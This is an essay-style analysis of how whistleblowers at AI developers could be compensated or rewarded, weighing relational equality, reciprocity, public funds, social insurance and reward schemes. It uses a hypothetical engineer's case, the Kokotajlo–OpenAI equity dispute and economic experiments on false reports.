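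Even for the engineer, Anderson's view supports only modest payments. In a footnote, she would give rich people who build holiday homes in disaster areas enough relief to get back on their feet, but would not replace everything they lost. The engineer might need help with rent and medical care during the year before she finds a job at $220,000, but the public would not have to replace her $500,000 in shares. The cleaner who lost her home after reporting a chemical leak has a much stronger claim. Keeping her housed might even cost more than the $30,000 she lost. Under reciprocity, the engineer has the stronger claim if both reports did enough good, because she lost 42 times as much.

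Anderson's view gives the engineer a stronger claim when the problem is exclusion from work. Anderson objects even to barriers that affect privileged people, such as the glass ceiling for female executives, because careers should be open to talent. If other firms refuse to hire the engineer because she told the truth, they put up a similar barrier. Anderson also holds that a remedy should match the injustice, and that unemployment insurance is a poor substitute for work. On this view, paying the engineer the $385,000 she lost because other firms were wary of her is second best to helping her return to her field.

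Anderson thinks that equals do not live at the mercy of others, and that consent does not make domination acceptable. An employer that can wipe out a worker's savings for speaking up has power over her even if it never uses it. Compensating her afterward does not remove this power, but a reliable promise of compensation would weaken it.

### Benefits nobody asked for

People who use products they cannot inspect cannot help relying on insiders to tell them when a safety test is false. This is a reply to the taxpayer who might say that he never asked for the engineer's warning, and so owes no more for it than he would owe a stranger who washed his windows while he was away and left a bill for $50. Anderson gives the same kind of reply to Rakowski, who makes a similar objection to sharing the cost of raising other people's children. She argues that anyone who plans to be alive when the next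 generation starts work cannot help demanding its labour.

This reply shows that people need warnings in general, but not that they must pay for every warning. A better answer contrasts the window washer with the neighbour who shut off the water. You would almost certainly have asked the neighbour for help if he could have reached you, but you may have been content with dirty windows. Like the neighbour, the engineer could not ask first, because asking the public whether it wanted to know about the test would have revealed the test. The neighbour also wants only the cost of his phone, while the window washer wants to be paid for a service. Reciprocity therefore supports compensating the engineer for her loss more strongly than it supports rewarding her for the value of her information.

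The objection is weakest where public officials have invited reports, as New York's attorney general has done with AI workers. It applies most strongly to people who would rather not have had the warning, such as an investor who was about to sell his shares in the developer at a price that depended on the false test. He lost money because of the disclosure, so he owes nothing under reciprocity. On Anderson's view, he must still contribute through his taxes, because what he owes the engineer does not depend on whether he gained from this report.

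### When nearly everyone benefits

If 50 million people each owe the engineer two and a half cents, collecting the money from each person would cost more than it brought in. Few would pay voluntarily, since each person's share makes no noticeable difference to her. A state can avoid both problems by paying her out of taxes, though taxpayers and beneficiaries are not exactly the same people.

The mismatch is serious for products sold around the world. Suppose only 10 million of the 50 million beneficiaries live in the engineer's country. Together they gain $600,000. Since they are a fifth of the beneficiaries, under reciprocity they should pay a fifth of her loss, or $252,000. If they paid the full $1.26 million, each would pay 12.6 cents for a gain of six cents, and people abroad would pay nothing.

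Each country could compensate its own whistleblowers and benefit from those in other countries. Among countries with similar industries, the costs would roughly even out. A country with most of the world's AI developers would pay more than its share, but it would also collect more tax from those developers. Anderson thinks the duties of joint production extend across borders, because people now depend on workers in almost every part of the world, but she does not work out what this implies for taxes.

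The number of beneficiaries matters less on Anderson's view, because the cleaner's fellow citizens owe her a decent minimum whether her report protected six people or six million. Relational equality therefore better supports helping whistleblowers whose reports did little good, while reciprocity better supports paying more than a minimum to those whose reports did a lot.

### Paying first and recovering later

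If the state paid the engineer's whole loss and did nothing more, the developer would keep her $500,000 in shares, and other employers would learn that taxpayers cover the cost of retaliation. This is a good reason for the public not to bear the final cost, but the state can still pay her first and then claim the money from the developer.

Suppose a fund pays the engineer $300,000 for her year without work and $60,000 for her legal fees. In return, it takes over her claim against the developer for that amount, so she cannot collect it twice. The fund then spends $40,000 suing the developer and has a 60% chance of recovering the $360,000. It gets back $216,000 on average, so the average cost to the public is $184,000. The engineer can still sue for the rest of her loss.

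The developer may end up paying more because the fund lets the engineer wait instead of settling early. Without it, if she has a mortgage and no income, she might accept $400,000 after six months to settle a $1.2 million claim. With a 60% chance of winning, the claim is worth $720,000 on average before costs, which is $320,000 more than the settlement.

A fund of this kind has to decide claims before a court has established the facts, so it will sometimes pay people whose employers had a good reason to dismiss them. It could demand the money back from anyone who knowingly made a false report, but careful workers would be afraid to use the fund if everyone who lost in court had to repay it. The public also has to pay when the developer is bankrupt or has broken no law.

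South Korea's relief money already works much like this. By contrast, the European Union's whistleblower directive lets member states offer financial assistance and psychological support to whistleblowers in legal proceedings, but does not require them to and sets no amount.

A levy on developers could pay for the fund's losses. Anderson supports a cigarette tax that covers the medical costs of smoking, because smokers then pay in advance and nobody has to refuse them treatment later. Under a similar levy, 20 AI developers sharing a cost of $2 million a year would each pay $100,000. An honest developer could object to paying for dishonest ones, and the state could partly answer this objection by charging more to developers that have retaliated before.

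### Damages or social insurance

A court can fit damages to the engineer by considering her shares, her likely promotions and the years she would have stayed. But she has to show that the developer fired her because of the report, and both sides may spend years and a lot of money arguing about it.

General social insurance, such as unemployment benefit and public health care, pays for certain kinds of need, usually without an inquiry into whether the employer retaliated. Anderson prefers this approach because it protects people without judging how they came to need help. A whistleblower can receive the money within weeks and does not have to tell a new employer or a government office that she blew the whistle.

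The main drawback is that the payment can fall far short of the loss. Suppose unemployment insurance replaces 60% of pay for a year, up to $60,000. A cleaner who loses a year's pay of $30,000 would receive $18,000. The engineer would receive $60,000, less than 5% of her loss. She would also get the same terms as a colleague who was laid off, although the public owes her something for the warning as well.

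Social insurance is therefore a good way to meet Anderson's demand that nobody fall too far, but a poor way to share the cost of a warning. The two systems work best together. The insurance covers food, rent and medical care from the start, the fund covers legal fees and some lost pay, and damages from the employer cover the rest. Each later payment should exclude losses already covered, or the engineer could receive more than she lost.

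### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

A case in 2024 showed the difficulty of paying people before their losses are certain. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and worked on forecasts of AI progress. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he became so worried that in 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". Altman claimed to agree, Kokotajlo said, but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

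OpenAI paid its staff partly in units similar to shares. Vox obtained a letter requiring departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units they had already earned. The release included a promise never to disparage the company. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign, the company told him he would not be able to join future sales of units. Because OpenAI was private and controlled those sales, he could have kept his units but been unable to sell them.

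Kokotajlo refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million. On LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, he said it was unclear how to value the equity but that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million, the rest of the family's net worth would be no more than about $300,000. Even after refusing, he was not entirely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

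After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by him, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI sent former employees a memo. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not people had signed, and released former staff from their non-disparagement promises unless those were mutual.

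Kokotajlo had been ready to give up his equity, which was most of his family's wealth, but he confirmed that month that he still had it. Some doubt remained about whether OpenAI could stop its critics from selling their units. The company told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change. When US senators later asked it to give up any power to exclude critics from sales, it repeated only that it would not cancel vested equity.

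### Refund, legal defence or prize

Before the reversal, a LessWrong user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work refund part of Kokotajlo's loss. A full refund might be too much for the funders, simeon_c thought, but a substantial fraction would reward what Kokotajlo had done and encourage others to refuse such agreements. Another supporter proposed paying whistleblowers half of what they lose, which would have been $850,000 by Kokotajlo's estimate. This was meant to leave people with families a loss they could bear.

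Both proposals rest partly on reciprocity, because the donors saw his freedom to speak as a benefit to everyone worried about AI. But a worker deciding whether to sign cannot count on a fundraiser that nobody has started yet, and someone whose case attracts less attention may receive nothing.

A commenter in simeon_c's thread replied that paying for legal action against OpenAI might be better than refunding former employees. The commenter doubted that a court would let the company take back vested equity. One ruling against the company could protect every former employee, including those who had never heard of the refund idea, and donors would avoid rewarding OpenAI for bad behaviour. Another participant thought legal defence was a slightly better use of money, but that both were probably worth funding.

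The case for legal action is strong when many workers face the same contract term and it is probably unlawful. Suppose 50 people each have $1 million at stake, and a lawsuit costing $2 million has a 50% chance of freeing all of them from the term. Donors who funded it would protect $25 million on average, while the same $2 million would pay half refunds to only four people. But a lawsuit may take years, and it wouldn't help a worker whose employer has acted within the law.

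A simple refund can also cover a loss that the whistleblower later recovers. If donors had given Kokotajlo $850,000 in early May, he would have had both the money and the equity a few weeks later, after OpenAI's reversal. They could have avoided this by making the payment a loan, to be repaid if he recovered the equity. A public fund can avoid it by taking over the worker's claim.

The supporter who proposed matching losses also suggested an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for someone in AI who had made a personal sacrifice to keep their integrity. Investigators would first check the person's story, and then judges who had shown integrity themselves would choose the winner. The investigators would aim to be at least 90% confident that the judges would still endorse the award in ten years. The prize would have covered less than 6% of the equity Kokotajlo put at risk, so it could not replace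 compensation. It would still have been worth giving after OpenAI's reversal, because he took the same risk whether or not OpenAI carried out its threat.

### Was Kokotajlo a whistleblower?

When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he had not yet disclosed much to anyone outside OpenAI. He explained on LessWrong that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company and was not sure what he would want to say. When he told Altman to pivot to safety, he was warning someone who could act on it, but the warning was closer to advice about priorities than to a disclosure of something Altman did not know.

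In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter calling for AI workers to be free to raise concerns in public. He also told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. He had heard the claim about approval second-hand, and Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. If he sincerely believed what he said, an error would not count against his good faith.

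News outlets called the group whistleblowers, although a Platformer headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, questioned how much they had disclosed. Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, argued that AI workers should be free to discuss dangers even when no one has broken the law. Under the broad definition, Kokotajlo became a whistleblower no later than June.

But the threat to his equity came earlier, when he refused to promise silence. Under a fund that covered only losses caused by a disclosure, he would have received nothing even if OpenAI had cancelled all his equity. That would be hard to defend, because a worker who signs away her right to speak may never make the disclosure that the fund exists to support. Under the reciprocity argument, the public would owe him little until he said something useful, but OpenAI's other former employees would already have owed him something,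 because the publicity that followed his refusal helped free them from a lifelong promise of silence. Some of them had millions of dollars at stake.

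## Rewards for information instead of compensation

Supporters of rewards would pay the engineer for her information, regardless of what she lost by disclosing it. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025), a briefing note, explains that reward schemes exist mainly to help authorities detect and deter crime. Fairness to the whistleblower is at most a side benefit.

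### The argument from incentives

Wrongdoing at a firm is often obvious to its employees but hard for outsiders to see. An inspector might need months to discover that the AI developer falsified a safety test, whereas the engineer learned it by doing her job. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati adds that investigations use up resources, while a reward only moves money from one person to another.

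Silence is the safe choice for an employee who knows of wrongdoing, and other people get nearly all the benefit if she speaks. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites a study of 216 securities lawsuits against large US companies, in which employees had brought forward only about 18% of the cases.

Compensation can reduce a whistleblower's financial loss from reporting, but it can't leave her better off than if she had stayed silent. If the engineer has a 60% chance of recovering her full $1.26 million loss, her expected loss is still $504,000. Even if she were certain to recover it, she would only break even, after a long and unpleasant dispute. A reward can be larger than the loss, so it can make up for the risk of getting nothing. She also doesn't have to prove retaliation to receive it.

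The argument for rewards is that they change what people do, so it doesn't show that someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, who acted before anyone had promised a reward, is owed one.

There is some evidence that rewards work. Butler and colleagues report a finding by Dyck, Morse and Zingales about the False Claims Act, a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Employees uncovered 41% of corporate frauds in sectors where they could earn a reward under the Act, and 14% in other sectors. The sectors may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Tutton and Brand (2024) reviewed the research for Australia and concluded that a reward programme would be an evidence-based reform.

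### Givati's model

Givati's model has one employer and one employee. The employer decides whether to break the law, and the employee then decides whether to report it. Reporting has a personal cost, such as ostracism or worse job prospects, and the report may fail because the agency is unconvinced or overworked. The employee can also report a violation that never happened, and has some chance of being believed.

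In a simplified model, an employee who cares only about money will report if the chance of a reward multiplied by its size exceeds her personal cost. If reporting would cost the engineer $1.26 million and has a 60% chance of leading to a reward, the reward must be more than $2.1 million.

The employer compares its gain from breaking the law with the fine it can expect. If the developer saves $500,000 by falsifying the test, a $2 million fine deters it only if the chance of having to pay is above 25%. With a $1 million fine, the chance would have to be above 50%, so a larger reward would be needed to persuade more employees to report. Givati (2017) concludes in *Of Snitches and Riches* that minor violations may require larger rewards than serious ones, because the law often punishes them more lightly.

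False reports can also justify a larger reward. Suppose the developer has a 35% chance of paying the $2 million fine if it breaks the law and a 5% chance if it obeys. Breaking the law then raises its expected fine by $600,000, which is enough to deter it. If false reports succeed more often and an innocent developer's risk rises to 15%, breaking the law adds only $400,000, and the developer will falsify the test. A larger reward can restore the difference by prompting more true reports than false ones. But if the risk of false reports is high enough, the necessary reward would tempt too many liars, so Givati concludes that offering no reward is better.

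The employee's personal cost has a similar effect. Givati suggests that young workers at a start-up may need larger rewards than older workers about to retire from a car manufacturer, because the younger workers have more of a career to lose. But when the cost is very high, the best reward in the 2016 model is zero, because letting the violation happen is better than having someone suffer so much to expose it.

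The size of the loss matters even when the aim is only to get information. A whistleblower who has been ruined has a larger claim to compensation than one who has lost a month's pay, whereas in Givati's model the prospect of ruin can be a reason not to encourage someone to report at all. That may be sensible for a minor tax fraud, but it is hard to accept when thousands of lives are in danger.

### What US programmes pay

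Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and receive up to 30% of the recoveries and fines if the suit succeeds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the monetary sanctions collected if they provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action. The IRS, the US tax authority, pays 15 to 30% of what it collects, and it awarded the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million. Givati notes that neither agency's rules on award size include the three factors in his 2017 model: the violator's gain, the whistleblower's personal cost and the chance that a report succeeds.

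Suppose the engineer's report leads to a $2 million fine and she is entitled to the SEC's percentages. She would receive between $200,000 and $600,000, which is less than half of her $1.26 million loss even at the highest rate. She would need 63% of the fine to cover the loss.

| Fine collected | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $4.2 million | $420,000 | $1,260,000 |
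| $12.6 million | $1,260,000 | $3,780,000 |

A cleaner who lost $30,000 for handing over the same test results would receive the same $200,000 to $600,000, at least six times her loss. Both women would also have to wait until the authorities had won the case and collected the money. If the developer went bankrupt first, they might get nothing.

Supporters of rewards can reply that the engineer may still sue the developer for her losses. This is a good reply, but it means the reward adds to compensation instead of replacing it. If she received both in full, she would be up to $600,000 better off than if she had kept quiet. The developer could not fairly ask to deduct the reward from what it owes her, because the reward pays for her information and a deduction would make the public pay for the developer's retaliation.

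### Does money spoil the motive?

Some people object that whistleblowers should act from duty or concern for others, and that paying them makes them informers for hire. But the falsified test is equally dangerous whatever the engineer's reason for reporting it, and many whistleblower laws already disregard motive. The charge of greed is also implausible when the reward is smaller than the loss. If the fine were $2 million and the engineer received a reward but no compensation, she would still be at least $660,000 worse off.

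A more practical worry is that rewards might reduce reporting. If people blow the whistle partly because others will admire them, they may be less willing to do it if others could suspect them of wanting the money. In 2014 British financial regulators advised Parliament against rewards, arguing that there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. Butler and colleagues say that claim was incorrect.

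A laboratory experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested this worry. Each "firm" had a manager and two employees, who first worked on tasks together to build loyalty. Six other participants in each session played the public. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by solving hard multiplication problems or by "breaking the law", which cost each member of the public $1. The employees shared half of the fund, so they gained from the crime.

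Each employee had to say in advance whether she would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost her $2.50 and cost the manager $7. In some sessions she received a $5 reward for reporting, which left her $2.50 ahead. The researchers also varied whether the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the crime cost them money. The table gives the share of employees who were willing to report.

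| Condition | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased willingness to report in three of the four conditions. The public didn't seem to think less of whistleblowers who were offered money. Nobody sent a frowning face to a whistleblower who had been offered a reward, while a few people sent one to whistleblowers who hadn't been offered one.

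The exception was the condition in which the public knew about its loss but could not send messages. Five of 24 employees were willing to report for a reward, compared with five of 22 without one. The researchers speculate that money may have displaced the employees' wish to do the right thing, or that some employees turned it down to prove their loyalty to themselves. This condition is the most similar to a confidential report about a danger the public already understands, so it matters for whistleblowers at AI developers. But the groups were small, so the result may be due to chance.

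The experiment is better evidence about social approval than about careers. Giving up $2.50 is far less serious than risking a home, and the reward was always larger than the cost. The experiment also did not establish that rewards deter crime, because only about 8% of managers broke the law and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

### False reports and late reports

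Rewards might also tempt people to lie. According to the economics paper *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US programmes. One likely reason is that they pay only after successful enforcement, so a liar has to deceive investigators and perhaps a court. The paper's model implies that where retaliation is severe, both rewards and penalties for fraudulent reports should be larger, and that such programmes need accurate courts. The penalties should apply only to people who knew their reports were false. Otherwise an engineer who honestly misread a test could lose her job and then face prosecution.

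A reward based on the fine can also give a whistleblower a reason to wait. Suppose the fine would be $2 million today but $10 million in a year, because the developer will have sold the unsafe model to more customers. At a rate of 20%, the engineer's reward would rise from $400,000 to $2 million. Waiting is risky, since a colleague might report first and her information would no longer be original. An agency could also reduce her reward if she delayed unreasonably. *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated*, published by Whistleblower Network News, a site that campaigns for whistleblowers, quotes a professor named Iwasaki, who argues that people who care about others should report internally at once, even if they lose a reward by doing so. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about people who care more about the money.

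Large rewards may also discourage workers from telling their employers about a problem. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) models an employee who gives up the chance of a reward if she persuades her employer not to commit a crime. Once the reward is large enough, most employees in the model stop reporting internally. However, *Call on AI Companies*, a post asking AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisations. This is encouraging, although the figure excludes everyone whose report earned no award.

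Managers may also react to large rewards. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for reporting the defect is too large, the manager keeps quiet. At an AI developer, fewer engineers could then see the safety results, and fewer problems could get fixed.

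### Would firms avoid hiring whistleblowers?

De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, argue that rewards could harm workers who never report anything. Their model adds a hiring stage, in which a firm decides whether to hire a worker before it decides whether to commit a crime. A hired worker reports the crime if the reward exceeds his personal cost of reporting. The firm doesn't know that cost, but it knows how likely a worker is to report at a given reward. If it hires nobody, there is no witness.

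Suppose a firm could gain $150,000 from a crime that carries a $2 million penalty. If there is a 10% chance that a worker would report it, the expected penalty is $200,000. The firm will hire a worker who adds $180,000 to its profits and obey the law, because the worker is worth more than the crime. But it will turn away a worker who adds only $100,000 and commit the crime unobserved. Raising the reward therefore deters some crimes but keeps some people from being hired.

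De Mot and Mungan find that the best reward is still above zero. It rises with the harm from the crime and falls as the penalty rises, because a heavy penalty deters firms even if fewer workers report. In a special case where workers' productivity and firms' gains from crime both follow exponential distributions, the best expected penalty is

harm ÷ (1 + *k*),

where *k* measures how responsive hiring is to rewards compared with crime. Suppose the crime does $3 million of harm and the penalty is $2 million. If hiring and crime are equally responsive, *k* is 1 and the best expected penalty is $1.5 million, so the reward should be large enough that 75% of workers would report. If hiring is three times as responsive, the best expected penalty is $750,000, and the reward should be large enough for only 37.5% to report.

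They also find that basing rewards on the worker's productivity is better than basing them on the firm's gain from the crime. The regulator can then keep the expected penalty from exceeding what the worker adds, so the firm always has a reason to hire him. The regulator would offer more productive workers larger rewards. Since these workers usually have higher pay to lose, this would bring rewards a little closer to compensation.

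De Mot and Mungan acknowledge that their analysis is purely theoretical. Direct evidence is hard to find because managers who reject likely whistleblowers have good reason to hide it. Their best support is that former whistleblowers have trouble finding work, but a firm can identify a known whistleblower much more easily than it can predict who will become one.

The objection is also a poor reason to prefer compensation to rewards. Reliable compensation would make workers more likely to report too, so firms that fear whistleblowers would still have a reason to reject candidates who seem likely to report. AI developers may be less able than other firms to turn good candidates away, because skilled engineers add so much to their profits. But if they did reject people who seemed too conscientious, those people would be unable to prove what they had lost and would receive neither a reward nor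 compensation.

### Dangers that break no law

Suppose again that no law required the safety test. There would then be no fine, so a reward set as a percentage of the fine would be zero. Even a huge reward paid from other funds would not deter the developer in the way Givati's model describes, because in that model the reward deters by making a fine more likely. The reward could still bring out the information, and bad publicity might then put pressure on the developer, but that penalty is much less predictable.

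*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes AI workers having to rely on uneven state laws or try to connect their concerns to securities law. The engineer might argue that the false test misled the developer's investors. If the SEC agreed and fined the developer, she could earn a reward, but its size would depend on the offence against investors rather than the danger to the public.

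Some proposals to reward AI whistleblowers cover only conduct that is already illegal. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a law firm's memo, describes bills to create a whistleblower programme like the SEC's for export control violations, aimed partly at the smuggling of AI chips to China. Workers who are not US citizens could receive awards, which matters in an industry that employs many foreigners. But the programme would not reward a report about a dangerous model that never left the country.

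*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends federal protections and rewards for people who work at leading AI developers, as part of a plan in which developers would need a regulator's approval to train and release their most capable models. They would have to demonstrate safety through agreed experiments. Falsifying a test would then probably break the law, so a fine could be used to pay the engineer. But the reward would still depend on the fine, and would not help someone who reported a danger that the regulator's tests did not cover.

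*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting people who disclose dangers to the public whether or not the developer has broken a law. It proposes fines for retaliation rather than rewards for information. The fines would be proportional to the developer's revenue and would ideally go to the worker who was harmed. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, a fine of 0.1% would be $5 million, almost four times the engineer's loss. This payment differs from compensation because it can far exceed the loss, and from a reward for information because she would get nothing if the developer didn't retaliate. Its main advantage is that she could receive it even if the danger she disclosed was lawful, as long as the retaliation was unlawful.

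A government could also pay rewards out of taxes, based on the harm a report was likely to prevent. If the engineer's report prevented $3 million of expected harm, a reward of 10 to 30% would be $300,000 to $900,000. But if the developer persuaded officials that it had prevented only $500,000, she would receive at most $150,000. She would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and there might be no court case to test her claims. South Korea's discretionary awards for reports that recover no money don't require this estimate, but even the maximum would cover only 12% of her loss.

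Iwasaki suggests that rewards should "reflect the risks whistleblowers take", including dismissal and blacklisting. One way is to pay the engineer a percentage of any fine, but never less than her uncompensated loss. With a $2 million fine, she would then receive $1.26 million instead of at most $600,000. She would receive the same amount if there were no fine, but the payment would then effectively be compensation, and officials would still have to decide whether the danger she disclosed was serious enough to justify it.

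## Which disclosures and which losses should qualify

The engineer has been an easy case so far because she was right about the falsified test, she reported it to the regulator, and the developer fired her for it. Other claimants will be mistaken, spiteful or implicated in what they report, and some will resign before anyone can fire them. Whoever runs a compensation scheme has to decide which of these people to pay and work out what each one lost.

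### Honest mistakes

Suppose the engineer finds a file of test results copied from an older model and tells the regulator that the developer falsified the test. Any of her colleagues would have drawn the same conclusion, but the developer had run the test properly, and the file was a template that somebody forgot to delete. The developer fires her, and she loses $1.26 million.

Her report is a failed rescue under Thaysen and Albertsen's theory, but the foreseeability rule preserves her claim if she could not have known it would fail. If we use expected harm, her claim depends on how good her evidence looked. A true report would have prevented $3 million of expected harm. If the file made falsification 70% likely, her report was worth $2.1 million when she made it, and she can claim her whole loss. If the likelihood was only 30%, the report was worth $900,000 and she must bear $360,000 of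 her loss.

Under corrective justice, the developer still wronged her if it knew her mistaken report was honest. Similarly, a landlord may not evict a tenant for reporting a smell of gas that turns out to be paint. The developer therefore owes her the $1.2 million, but not the $60,000 in legal fees, because it was innocent and did not make the report necessary. If it believed after a careful inquiry that she had invented the story, it also made an honest mistake, and Spafford would spread the loss over everyone.

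Reciprocity is the weakest argument for compensating a good-faith whistleblower whose report was a false alarm, because nobody gained from it. Her supporters can reply that people benefit from having insiders who report what looks dangerous, just as they benefit from smoke alarms that sometimes go off for burnt toast.

### Belief or proof

A scheme can compensate anyone who reasonably believed what they reported, or only those who turn out to be right. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, call these rules belief-based and fact-based. A belief-based rule covers people who make an honest mistake, but it may also attract false reports, especially from people who expect to be fired for poor work and want protection.

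*Whistleblower Protection* (2020), by the same three economists, tested this worry with 648 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, groups of four played an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer could gain 50 points by an act that harmed the third party, who lost 70 points, or 50 if the prosecutor caught it. The employee could ask the prosecutor to investigate, even if the employer was innocent. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had made such a report. An investigation revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.

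Unless a protection rule prevented it, the employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40. About half the employees produced 80 points and the others 30, while a replacement produced 70. Employers therefore had a reason to dismiss the less productive employees whether or not they reported anything, and those employees had a reason to report an innocent employer if doing so would save their jobs.

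The economists' model assumes that employees dislike leaving misconduct undetected and that some employers dislike keeping a whistleblower. It predicts that if any report brings protection, employees will report all misconduct, but the less productive ones will also make false reports. Misconduct should still fall, because employers of productive workers can no longer expect them to stay silent. If protection requires proof, false reports should disappear and misconduct should fall further.

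The table shows the results, including those from the paper's 2018 version. The first figure in each pair is for less productive employees or their employers, and the second is for productive employees or their employers.

| Protection rule | Would report real misconduct | Would report an innocent employer | Reports investigated | Employers who misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
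| Any report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| Report that leads to an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 79% | 31% / 56% |
| Proven misconduct only | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% | 20% / 46% |
| Proven misconduct only, but investigations miss 30% | 86% / 76% | 22% / 17% | 73% | 32% / 65% |

Protection made employees more willing to report real misconduct, but it did not reduce misconduct. Among employers of productive workers, misconduct rose from 42% to 56%, though the rise was not statistically significant. Prosecutors had become less responsive to reports. The scoring helps to explain this, because a prosecutor could expect to gain points from an investigation only if the chance that the employer was guilty exceeded two thirds. The share of reported employers who were guilty fell from 71% without protection to 58% when any report brought protection.

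Requiring proof removed most of the false reports. It also halved misconduct by employers of less productive workers compared with protecting any report, though the improvement over no protection was not statistically significant. But false reports cannot fully explain why prosecutors investigated fewer reports when workers were protected. Under the proof rule, prosecutors still investigated fewer reports than without protection, even though false reports were no more common.

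Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend requiring proof. In their laboratory experiment the truth was revealed immediately, but real whistleblowers can wait years for a court to establish it. They cite Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. Investigators can also miss misconduct, and when the researchers allowed for this, employers misbehaved more often.

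A proof requirement leaves the engineer with a large risk. Say she is 80% sure the developer falsified the test, and investigators would miss 30% of real falsifications. Then she has a 56% chance of qualifying for compensation, and her expected uncompensated loss is $554,400. That is well above the $200,000 we earlier supposed she could be morally required to lose, so she could reasonably keep quiet even though she is probably right.

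The experiment also tested job protection, not compensation. The less productive employees gained from false reports because protection saved jobs they were about to lose. They should receive no compensation, since they would have lost those jobs anyway. So if officials measure losses accurately, they remove much of the temptation to lie that a proof requirement is meant to address, and they can still pay people who made honest mistakes. Officials won't always know who was about to be fired, but performance reviews written before the report are good evidence.

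### True reports that change nothing

If the engineer is right but an understaffed regulator ignores her report, the developer still owes her the same amount, because firing her was just as wrong. Reciprocity implies that the public owes her nothing because it gained nothing, which seems unfair when its own regulator failed to act on her warning. Similarly, if a neighbour breaks his phone shutting off your water and you foolishly turn it back on, you should still pay for the phone.

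For Thaysen and Albertsen, the whistleblower's claim would depend on what she could foresee. If everyone in the industry knew that the regulator ignored such reports, she should have sent hers elsewhere, and her claim is weak. Anderson's democratic equality would protect her from poverty whether or not she could have foreseen this, and a reward based on fines would pay her nothing.

Several people may also give the same warning. Suppose five engineers, each unaware of the others, report the test on the same day and lose $1.26 million each. Any one report would have been enough, so no single report changed the outcome. Under Thaysen and Albertsen's theory, each engineer could still claim her full loss, for a total of $6.3 million, because none could have foreseen the duplication. Reciprocity limits the total to the $3 million of harm that the reports prevented, or $600,000 each. The larger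 sum seems right when the developer pays, since it chose to fire all five, but it is harder to justify to taxpayers.

### Spite and complicity

Suppose the engineer is right about the test but reports it mainly to ruin the manager who passed her over for promotion. The developer would have fired someone with better motives for the same report, so she has the same claim under corrective justice. Her report also protects the public just as well. Temkin would probably give her less, because his idea of fairness depends partly on what people morally deserve.

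Law-makers also disagree about motive. Bigus and Momsen's *Whistleblowing: Legal Provisions, Theory and Empirical Evidence* contrasts the European Union's directive, which disregards motive, with German law, in which it can matter. A British tribunal can cut compensation by up to 25% for lack of good faith, which would cost the engineer as much as $315,000. But such a cut encourages employers to search a whistleblower's messages for signs of a grudge, and most people who have worked under a dishonest manager will have written something unkind about him. It seems better to penalise spiteful acts than the motive itself. If the engineer also publishes the manager's medical records, for example, she should bear any resulting loss. Someone who knowingly reports a falsehood is not acting in good faith and should receive nothing.

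Whether accomplices should qualify is harder to decide. Bigus and Momsen note that neither the European nor the German rules explicitly include or exclude people who took part in the wrongdoing, though German courts can give a lighter sentence to an offender who helps to solve a serious crime. Under Thaysen and Albertsen's theory, an engineer who knowingly signed false tests has little or no claim, though the developer still owes her for the retaliation. Anyone who cares mainly about getting information would want to pay her, because accomplices often have the best evidence.

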